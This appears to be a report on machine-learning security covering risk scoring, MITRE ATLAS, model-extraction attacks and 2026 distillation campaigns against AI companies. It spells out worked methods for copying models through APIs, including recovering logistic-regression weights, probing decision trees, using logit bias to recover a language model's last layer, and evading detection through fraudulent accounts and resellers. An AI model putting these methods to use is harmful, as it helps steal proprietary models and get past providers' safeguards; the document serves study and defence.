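### What the proposal leaves out

Gupta and Galinkin did not build the system they describe. They leave a prototype, and trials with a few early adopters, to future research.

They don't define the risk score either. The one existing measure they discuss is exposure, which Carlini and colleagues developed to detect when a neural network has memorised a secret. The tester plants a random secret in the training data, trains the model, and ranks all the possible secrets by how likely the model finds each one. If there are N possible secrets and the planted one comes out in place r, then

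exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

For a four-digit PIN, N is 10,000. If the model ranks the planted PIN first, exposure is about 13.3. If it ranks the PIN 5,000th, exposure is 1, which is about what chance would produce. Gupta and Galinkin consider this measure far too narrow, since a general score would also have to cover adversarial attacks, theft and inversion. They don't explain how to combine such different things into one number, or who should set the acceptable limit. An ordinary software test has a right answer, but leakage is a matter of degree. A level that is tolerable for film ratings may be unacceptable for HIV records, and the builder of a general-purpose model may not know which kind of data a deployer will use.

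The paper mentions misuse in its summary but not again. A pipeline probably could not test for it fully. A builder can check whether a chat assistant refuses to write a fraudulent demand for payment, but the same text may be legitimate from the hospital's billing office. The deployer would need to know which uses the builder forbids, but only 106 of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined had an acceptable-use policy.

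The paper offers little evidence that badges would change behaviour. It cites a 2018 study of npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, for its claim that people place more trust in projects with badges. Programmers can usually replace one package with another, but a hospital engineer who receives a model with a red badge may have no alternative and no authority to delay the launch. Publishing the results could also do harm. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* warns that attackers can read public security documentation too, and a badge for a failed privacy test would show them a weakness. A builder can send the results privately to its API customers, but not to strangers who download a model file.

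### False confidence

A passing result could also make deployers less careful. It shows only that the model passed the tests someone chose to run, but a busy engineer may assume the model is secure. This risk is greater for models than for ordinary code, because programmers generally know that a passing build can still contain bugs. The engineers Gupta and Galinkin want to help are unfamiliar with attacks on models, so they are unlikely to notice which tests are missing. The result can also go out of date when someone invents a new attack or the deployer retrains the model. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, and a single check at the handoff would not provide that continuous oversight.

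An existing score illustrates how a number can mislead. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, offers a tool that turns a model's Hugging Face page into an inventory called an AI bill of materials. It then scores the inventory's completeness, not the model's security. The tool works out the share of expected fields present in each of five categories, multiplies each share by a weight, adds up the results, and deducts a penalty if important fields are missing. The weights are 20 each for required fields, general metadata and basic identification, 30 for model-card information, and 10 for links. In Erfan and colleagues' data, the lowest shares in these categories were 100%, 40%, 71.5%, 6% and 50%. A model with all five would get

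20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1,

and a 5% penalty brings this down to 46.6, the lowest score in the whole study. So a model with almost no model-card information still gets nearly half marks. The required fields are technical ones, such as the inventory's format and serial number, and every model received all 20 points for them. Nearly every inventory also had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions said anything meaningful.

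Imperfect checks have made ordinary software safer, which is the best argument for using them on machine-learning models. Kumar and colleagues, whose survey of 28 organisations Gupta and Galinkin cite, describe how Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months in 2002 to fix known security bugs, after a worm had exploited a single faulty line of code. The company then made security checks a routine part of development. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of its SQL Server database. Other differences between these products may have contributed, but the checks were worth having without a guarantee of perfect security. Even when passing a test is uninformative, the builder can still learn from a failure, such as finding before release that a simple attack recovers patients' data from the model.

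This is a good argument for running the tests, but a weaker one for reducing the results to a badge. A deployer would be less likely to misread a result that listed the attack, the model version, the date and the success rate. That result would take longer to read, so it would lose some of the simplicity that attracted Gupta and Galinkin.

### What became of the parallel requests

Kumar and colleagues had made similar requests earlier in 2020. They wanted a shared catalogue of attacks on models, automatic attack tests in the build pipeline, and a way to register and score models' vulnerabilities.

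MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, already ran ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the methods that intruders use against ordinary computer systems. Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register attacks on machine learning there, so that security analysts could see both kinds together. MITRE and Microsoft instead produced a separate catalogue for machine learning, which MITRE and its partners renamed ATLAS in 2021. It borrows ATT&CK's format, and MITRE describes the two as complementary. ATLAS entries describe techniques, and case studies show how attackers or researchers have used them.

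ATLAS grew from 30 techniques and 13 case studies at its launch in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) to 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). By August 2026 it had 101 techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel. MITRE now updates it monthly and has added many attacks on AI agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). The contributors include banks and HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, so at least some deployers help to maintain it. Others are still getting to know it. In April 2026 the software consultancy Thoughtworks placed it in the category "Assess", for things worth exploring (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). A hospital can learn from ATLAS that membership inference exists and how it works, but not whether its own model is vulnerable.

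Progress on automatic tests is harder to judge. In 2020 the free tools mainly tested how models handle misleading inputs, and Kumar and colleagues left theft, inversion and membership inference to future research. MITRE's account of the ATLAS launch quotes one organisation that had automated parts of the framework to assess its critical AI systems continuously. Cunningham and Dotter describe newer scripts that simulate attacks on an organisation's chatbot through prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text the chatbot reads. In May 2026 MITRE still planned to release the code publicly. Little public evidence shows how many builders run such tests on every new version of a model. The approval gate described in *Towards Secure MLOps* automates tests of performance, not security.

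Scoring has made the least visible progress. In ordinary software, a flaw gets an identification number in a public database called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and a severity rating from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Kumar and colleagues give the example of CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer rated 7.5. Every company that used the browser could look up the number, check whether it had the affected version and decide how urgently to install the patch. This system works well for bugs in the software around a model but poorly for leaks in the model itself, because hospitals that train Epic's sepsis model on their own records can't rely on one another's ratings.

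ATLAS rates techniques for "maturity", but this rating grades the evidence that an attack works, such as whether researchers have made it work in a laboratory, rather than how badly it would affect a particular model. There has been more progress on the common definitions that Gupta and Galinkin thought a score would need. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which has the same title as the earlier classification by Vassilev and colleagues but focuses on attacks on AI agents. The draft defines terms for other standards to use, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 18 December.

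## Copying a model by sending it queries

For some kinds of model, anyone who knows the design can work out in advance how many queries a copy will take, so a builder can give a deployer an unusually precise warning about model extraction. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML had begun to let customers upload data, train a model on it in the cloud and query it through an API. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the classic demonstration of extraction, showed that a buyer could often copy such a model for a few cents.

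### Solving for the weights

Their simplest attack works on logistic regression, a common type of model for yes-or-no questions. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the intercept, and converts the total z into a confidence p between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weights are secret, but the formula is in every textbook and is easy to reverse:

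z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This total, the logit, is linear in the inputs, so each confidence score gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. With d weights and one intercept to find, the attacker needs d + 1 queries, chosen so that none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends three queries.

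| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The table rounds each confidence to three decimals, but the unrounded values give these weights exactly. If the API rounds to two decimals and returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker gets weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and an intercept of 0.49. The copy's confidences are then slightly wrong, but its yes-or-no outputs hardly change. The original outputs yes when x₂ is below 2x₁ + 0.5, and the copy when x₂ is below 1.99x₁ + 0.5.

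Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on a range of public datasets and copied them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on how many input features the model has, not on the size of its training set. An outsider could therefore copy a model trained on a million hospital records, collected over years, with as few queries as a model with the same number of features trained on a thousand.

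Neural networks and models with more than two possible answers produce nonlinear equations. The attacker can still solve them approximately by adjusting a candidate model until its confidences match the ones the API returned, which is much like ordinary training. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

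### Decision trees and the commercial services

This method fails on a decision tree, which puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence, so a small change to an input usually leaves the output unchanged and yields no equation.

The confidence often differs from leaf to leaf, so it also shows the attacker which leaf an input has reached. The attacker starts with a random input and varies one feature at a time. Suppose an object of size 50 gets one confidence, and objects of size 0 and 100 get two others. The attacker repeatedly halves the gaps between these sizes and finds that the confidence changes at 40 and at 60, so the first leaf covers sizes between those values. Inputs just outside that range lead to new leaves, and the attacker repeats the search from there until no unexplored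 leaves remain.

BigML's API accepted queries with missing features and returned the prediction at the point in the tree where it needed a missing value. An attacker could therefore start with an empty query and uncover the tree from the top down. This top-down method could copy the whole tree even where many leaves shared a confidence value and the first method copied only part of it. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. The first method's copy matched it on 92% of test inputs, and the top-down method's copy matched it on all of them.

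The team then attacked the live services. On BigML they copied a credit-risk decision tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. On Amazon they used 650 queries, costing seven cents, to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, and 1,485 queries, costing fifteen cents, to copy one that predicts income from census data. All three copies were equivalent to the originals. The team had trained the original models themselves, in their own accounts, so these results show that the services could be attacked this way but aren't evidence that anyone had stolen a customer's model.

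### Exact copies and useful ones

Copying a large neural network is harder, and how hard depends on the thief's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. A high-fidelity copy makes the same predictions on realistic inputs, including the same mistakes. An accurate copy only has to do the task well. If a hospital's model wrongly rates patients on a certain drug as low-risk, a high-fidelity copy will too, while an accurate copy may get them right. An accurate copy is enough for a competitor who wants a product, but an attacker who wants to practise fooling the original needs a high-fidelity one.

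A functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. For example, doubling all the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it often leaves every output unchanged, in which case no number of queries can distinguish the two versions.

The usual way to get an accurate copy is to collect unlabelled examples, have the target model label them, and train a new model on the answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this to an image classifier with 193 million weights, which its builders had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They queried it with about 130,000 images from a public collection. The best copy had the right answer among its first five guesses 86.2% of the time, slightly better than the 85.1% for the same network trained on the collection's own labels, but well below the original's 97.2%. Models for simpler tasks were much easier to copy.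 For recognising digits in photographs of house numbers, 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled photographs produced a copy with 95.8% accuracy, compared with the original's 97.4%.

Copies trained this way don't match the victim model perfectly. In one experiment, the attacker had the victim model's exact training data and even the random numbers used in its training. The copy still agreed with the victim model on only 93.7% of test images, because tiny variations in the graphics processors' arithmetic made the two training runs diverge. Agreement fell to 74% on images altered to mislead the victim model.

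To do better, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights directly. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their total input is negative and pass the total on when it is positive. If an attacker moves an input in one direction, the output follows straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The change of slope at a bend depends on that unit's weights, so the attacker can recover the weights by measuring the change in every input direction. On networks with one hidden layer and up to 50,000 weights, the copies matched the victim on all 10,000 test images. The smallest network, with 12,500 weights, took about 150,000 queries. The attack needed raw outputs with about sixteen significant digits, and any of the usual restrictions on outputs would have stopped it.

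Laboratory results can also overstate the danger to real models, because researchers usually test attacks on small models they have trained themselves, often not very well. For *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead collected 910 image classifiers that other people had published. The better a published benchmark model was at its task, the worse the copies tended to be, and copying failed against a network with 145 million weights. A deployer of a small risk score therefore has more reason to worry about copying than a deployer of a large image model, although the large model probably cost far more to build.

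### Part of a language model

An attacker may also copy only part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of language models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Before each choice, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token, to give every token a score called a logit. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. A typical model might have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

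This difference in size limits which outputs are possible. In a toy model with a width of 2 and three tokens, A, B and C, the logit of A might be the first number in the list, the logit of B the second, and the logit of C their sum. The outputs for all prompts then lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can find it from two independent outputs, because every later output will be a combination of those two. In a real model, the attacker collects outputs for many random prompts and counts how many are independent. The count stops growing at the model's width, h. On five of six open models used as a check, the method was off by at most one. It gave 757 for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, because that model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

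The same outputs reveal the last layer, W, but only in the form WG, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes the columns of W. A model that used WG as its last layer and reversed the mixing in the list of numbers before it would produce the same outputs.

No commercial API returned 100,000 logits at once. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the top five tokens. It also let users add a number to the logit of any token they chose, a feature called logit bias, which developers use to steer a model towards or away from particular words. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the most likely. For each boosted token i, with y for the logarithms returned and z for the original logits,

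z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

Each query thus revealed four logits relative to R, and about 25,000 queries would cover a vocabulary of 100,000.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
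| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attacks and confirmed that all five widths were right, but asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). OpenAI's agreement with one team could not keep the width secret because any customer could measure it.

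The stolen last layer is a small part of the model, holding about 0.4% of the weights in LLaMA 65B, one of the open models in the study. The model's width gives a competitor a clue to its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer itself and no obvious way to recover the layers before it.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them, which made the attack harder or more expensive but not impossible. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a user of OpenAI's API could still find the probability of any token by searching for the smallest bias that made the model choose it. In October 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta judged in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI's interfaces still met the conditions for the attack. The 2024 measurements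 give an idea of how many extra queries an attacker needs without log-probabilities. The best method that used them needed a quarter of a query per logit, and the best one without them needed 3.7, about fifteen times as many.

### Extraction research in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on exact copying comes from cryptographers, who treat a network's weights much like the secret key of a cipher. They have focused on APIs that return only a label. The attacker then can't see the output bend, but can trace the border between two labels, which also bends where a unit switches on or off. An attack presented in 2025 appeared to do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that some units are almost always on, and that a single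 one can block the attack. Catching such a unit switching gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed recovering the missing weights from the next layer instead.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) then removed a computational bottleneck, making the attack several orders of magnitude faster on small networks. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* what they believe is the first complete labels-only extraction of deep networks trained on real data. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The originals had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each, and the attacker had to know the architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input.

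These attacks are far from able to copy a commercial language model, which takes tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, contains components the attacks can't handle, returns less precise outputs and is vastly larger. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) takes a first step toward handling one of those components, attention, which lets a model relate different parts of a text. The paper studies a simplified setting and claims no immediate practical consequences.

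Learning more about the last layer also takes many queries and a lot of computing. Language models usually rescale their list of numbers to a standard length just before the last layer, so the possible lists lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who worked out the ellipse would know much more about W. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with a width of 64. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the width, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. A model of width 4,096 is 64 times wider, so it would take more than 260,000 times as many queries and about 69 billion times as much computing. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) cites a somewhat faster algorithm but still describes the attack as demanding in practice. A better algorithm could make it easier,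 since nobody has proved that the problem must be this hard.

Researchers have also looked for patterns in a model's behaviour instead of its weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged the logits for many prompts and responses in large tables and found that a few patterns explain most of each table. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated prompts, even nonsensical ones. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses this finding to develop a theory of how to learn a whole model from queries. If the theory leads to a practical attack, the attack would copy what the model does without recovering any particular layer.

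For now, partial theft is more practical than full theft. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) shows how to infer from ordinary answers how a model that reads images cuts them into patches, and how to use this to design images that mislead it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of models sold as services, describes a tool that can identify which of 42 language models an application uses, with over 95% accuracy, after eight exchanges. Companies that want the abilities of a rival's model rather than its weights can train their own model on its written answers, without needing any scores.

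### Who sets the price of a copy

In 2016 Amazon's API returned confidence scores with 16 significant digits, and BigML's returned them with five decimal places. Customers who trained a model on either service and opened it to others exposed scores of that precision, probably without thinking of the precision as a security setting. The provider knew the model's type and number of inputs, so it could have calculated the cost of copying the model and shown it to the customer, who knew what the model was worth. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 predictions, the owner of a model with 40 inputs would have earned about two cents from a buyer who copied it and had no further need to pay for predictions.

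A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may be more exposed to copying than it realises. One way to fine-tune with little computation is to leave a public model unchanged and train only a new last layer. An attacker who identifies the public model can run it and calculate the new layer's exact inputs, so the layer behaves like a logistic regression with known inputs. Zhou and colleagues list the recovery of such layers among the earliest attacks on language models. If the public model has a width of 768, then 769 suitable queries with full confidence scores are enough to recover the layer, however large the public model is. The public model's builder can't warn the deployer because it doesn't know the product exists, and the deployer may assume that a large neural network is too complicated to copy.

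OpenAI both built the language models and operated the API, so the knowledge only had to be shared within one company, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent the problem. Logit bias and log-probabilities are useful features that look harmless separately, and a product team would have little reason to connect them with the shape of the last layer.

Some deployers can reasonably accept the risk. A hospital that doesn't sell its model loses little income if someone copies it, but it should still consider that a copy can make other attacks easier. When Tramèr and colleagues set out to reconstruct the faces of 40 people from a face-recognition model, copying the model first cut the number of queries to the original by a factor of about 20.

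### What the defences cost honest users

The most obvious defence is to return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues measured how much this raises the number of queries.

| Victim model | With confidence scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, perfect match | 827 queries, over 99% match |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, perfect match | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% match |
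| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% match | 108,200 queries, 99.2% match |

Returning only labels makes a copy 20 to 100 times more expensive, but at Google's old price even the most expensive copy in the table would cost $54. This is a strong defence only if each query is expensive or the model is large.

Returning only labels can also make a model much less useful. Hospitals need different cutoffs for Epic's sepsis model. If Epic returned only "sepsis" or "no sepsis", it would have to choose one cutoff for everybody, and hospitals couldn't rank patients by urgency. Clinicians who use the opioid screener see only an alert, so its deployer could keep the scores on the server with little effect on their work.

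Rounding confidence values takes less away from honest users than withholding them, but it also protects the model less. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened them, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding gave more protection to decision trees that predict a class, because more leaves then shared a confidence value. For most of the trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals seriously disrupted the attack. Few clinicians would miss the third decimal of a sepsis risk, but for rare conditions, rounding to two decimals would turn both a risk of 1 in 250 and a risk of 1 in 2,500 into zero.

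Refusing queries with missing values multiplied the number of queries needed to copy most decision trees by between 1.5 and just over 4. It would also turn away honest users whose data is incomplete, as medical records often are.

Adding random noise to the scores could stop the attack on the last layer, but enough noise to do so may also make the answers worse. A little randomness only makes the attack more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API already gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because different machines were running the model. They found a way to tell the variants apart, but the extra work raised their estimate of the attack's cost from $512 to $2,724. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding noise in extra dimensions attached to the last layer instead. This made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide to an attacker, instead of 768,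 while barely affecting its predictions.

For language models, a provider can also remove logit bias or forbid its use together with log-probabilities. The first option would break products that rely on logit bias to keep answers within a fixed format. The second leaves each feature available separately and makes the attack about ten times more expensive. A list of banned tokens could replace logit bias for some purposes and would block the attack. Weakening logit bias isn't enough. Carlini and colleagues designed an attack for a hypothetical API that returned only the top token's log-probability and allowed only two bias values, and it still recovered logits, though less precisely. Besides exposing the model, the top 20 logits can reveal input features unrelated to the user's question, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026).

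Query limits are hard to set because honest users often send more queries than thieves. Copying the average logistic regression in the 2016 experiments took 41 queries, while the sepsis model scored each patient 96 times a day. A thief can also split the queries among several accounts. Tracking queries across all accounts would help, but it requires keeping a central record of what everyone asks, which creates a privacy risk. Looking for suspicious patterns has the same drawback, and attackers can often disguise their queries.

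Controlling who chooses the inputs may work better inside a hospital. If the model accepts only records sent by the hospital's own system, an outsider can't submit invented patients. This makes labels-only attacks much harder, because they depend on inputs very close to the border between two answers. But equation solving doesn't need invented patients. A staff member who can see the inputs and exact scores of 41 sufficiently different real patients can copy a logistic regression with 40 inputs without sending any queries.

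## The distillation campaigns against American AI companies

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused seven Chinese companies of doing this without permission, often through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Much of the traffic came through resellers and other intermediaries, which made it hard to see who was asking and why.

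### How one model learns from another

Distillation needs a strong model, the teacher, and a model in training, the student. In the original method, which dates from 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The patient has a" and the teacher gives "fever" a probability of 0.7, "cough" 0.2 and "rash" 0.1. Training adjusts the student's own probabilities for these words, p₁, p₂ and p₃, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

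loss = −(0.7 ln p₁ + 0.2 ln p₂ + 0.1 ln p₃).

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in an AI research newsletter, points out that commercial APIs don't reveal enough for this method. An outsider sees only the word the teacher chose. If that word is "fever", the loss is just −ln p₁. The student can still learn that "cough" is a reasonable continuation, but only from many more answers.

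A distiller collects prompts that exercise a skill such as programming, sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers. It discards the poor answers and trains the student model to reproduce the rest word by word, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts at many tasks. Reinforcement learning then uses those grades to make the student more likely to repeat what scored well.

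The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is especially valuable to distillers because it shows how to get from the question to the solution. American companies now hide much of it and give customers a summary or an encrypted record instead. Anthropic found that a student model trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

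Licensed and unlicensed distillation follow the same steps but differ in whether the model's owner permits it. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) notes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that the Chinese company DeepSeek allows anyone to distil its R1 model. Other providers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

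Providers have enforced these terms unevenly. Interconnects reports no known action against any of the smaller model builders who broke them. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale.

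### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations on their own platforms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The staff profiles are better evidence than this switch, because ordinary customers also switch to new models. The post includes none of the underlying records.

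Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised means (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

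By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. The table shows the totals from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It also shows a daily average calculated from those totals, because the periods differ so much in length.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
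| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. The increase could come from more copying, better detection or both. Alibaba's figure covers part of the same period as the June letter, so the two can't be added together. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning, turned the results into training data for three versions of Qwen, and used Claude to help build its training systems. Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected, so some of its exchanges processed existing data rather than producing new material.

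Two days before that report, on 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (under its foreign brand, Z.AI) and a further company, StepFun. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew. They infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because scale shows how much data a company collected but not how much its models improved as a result.

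The advisory's account of DeepSeek's copying can't be right as written. It dates the copying for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. R1 appeared in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those and given too early an end date, but the advisory doesn't say so. The error doesn't show that DeepSeek copied nothing, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details without other evidence.

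Anthropic's report also does not support the advisory's claim that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The report describes Moonshot using the Opus models, and the only company it describes as trying to copy Fable is Zhipu, which gave up.

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed that it too had disrupted a campaign, whose first known activity was in early July. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, explains that the operators wanted its models' hidden reasoning. They manipulated their exchanges with the model so that it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking the encryption, entering a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

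### Resellers, cloud hosts and aggregators

Chinese customers can buy access to Claude on a grey market. Resellers known as transfer stations open accounts in bulk with false identities, or use stolen customer keys, to pass along their own customers' requests. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market that also serves professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people, and selling records of their customers' conversations to companies that build models. Some charge for a leading model but send the requests to a cheaper one.

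A distiller who buys access this way is hard to identify because its requests arrive alongside those of students writing essays and developers writing code. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and deliberately mixed distillation traffic with ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Requests can also come through cloud hosts, which sell several companies' models, or through aggregators, which give developers a single connection to many models. The three agencies report that aggregators automatically obscure data about the original user, and that distillers' software switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

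Suppose a company divides a million programming prompts among a reseller, a cloud host and an aggregator. The reseller knows who is paying, but it profits from the sale and has little reason to study the prompts. The cloud host sees a third of the prompts, under false names. Anthropic receives requests from hundreds of accounts that seem unrelated. OpenAI may be answering the same prompts, but it can't see Anthropic's traffic. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

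The agencies therefore recommend that model builders, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) criticises the campaign against distillation but agrees on this point, and proposes limited protection from antitrust law so that competitors can share such information. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies and tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

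Sharing traffic data would help much less where ordinary people wrote the prompts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors. People had used Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Only the seller and the buyer knew what would happen to the answers. The users were asking questions for their own purposes, so their requests contained no pattern of distillation to detect.

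Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations. Its published evidence is that the shell company hides its connection to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. The concealment is suspicious, but the choice of models is less so, since Chinese customers can't easily buy American models elsewhere.

### Customers whose requests went to Claude

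According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi models to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

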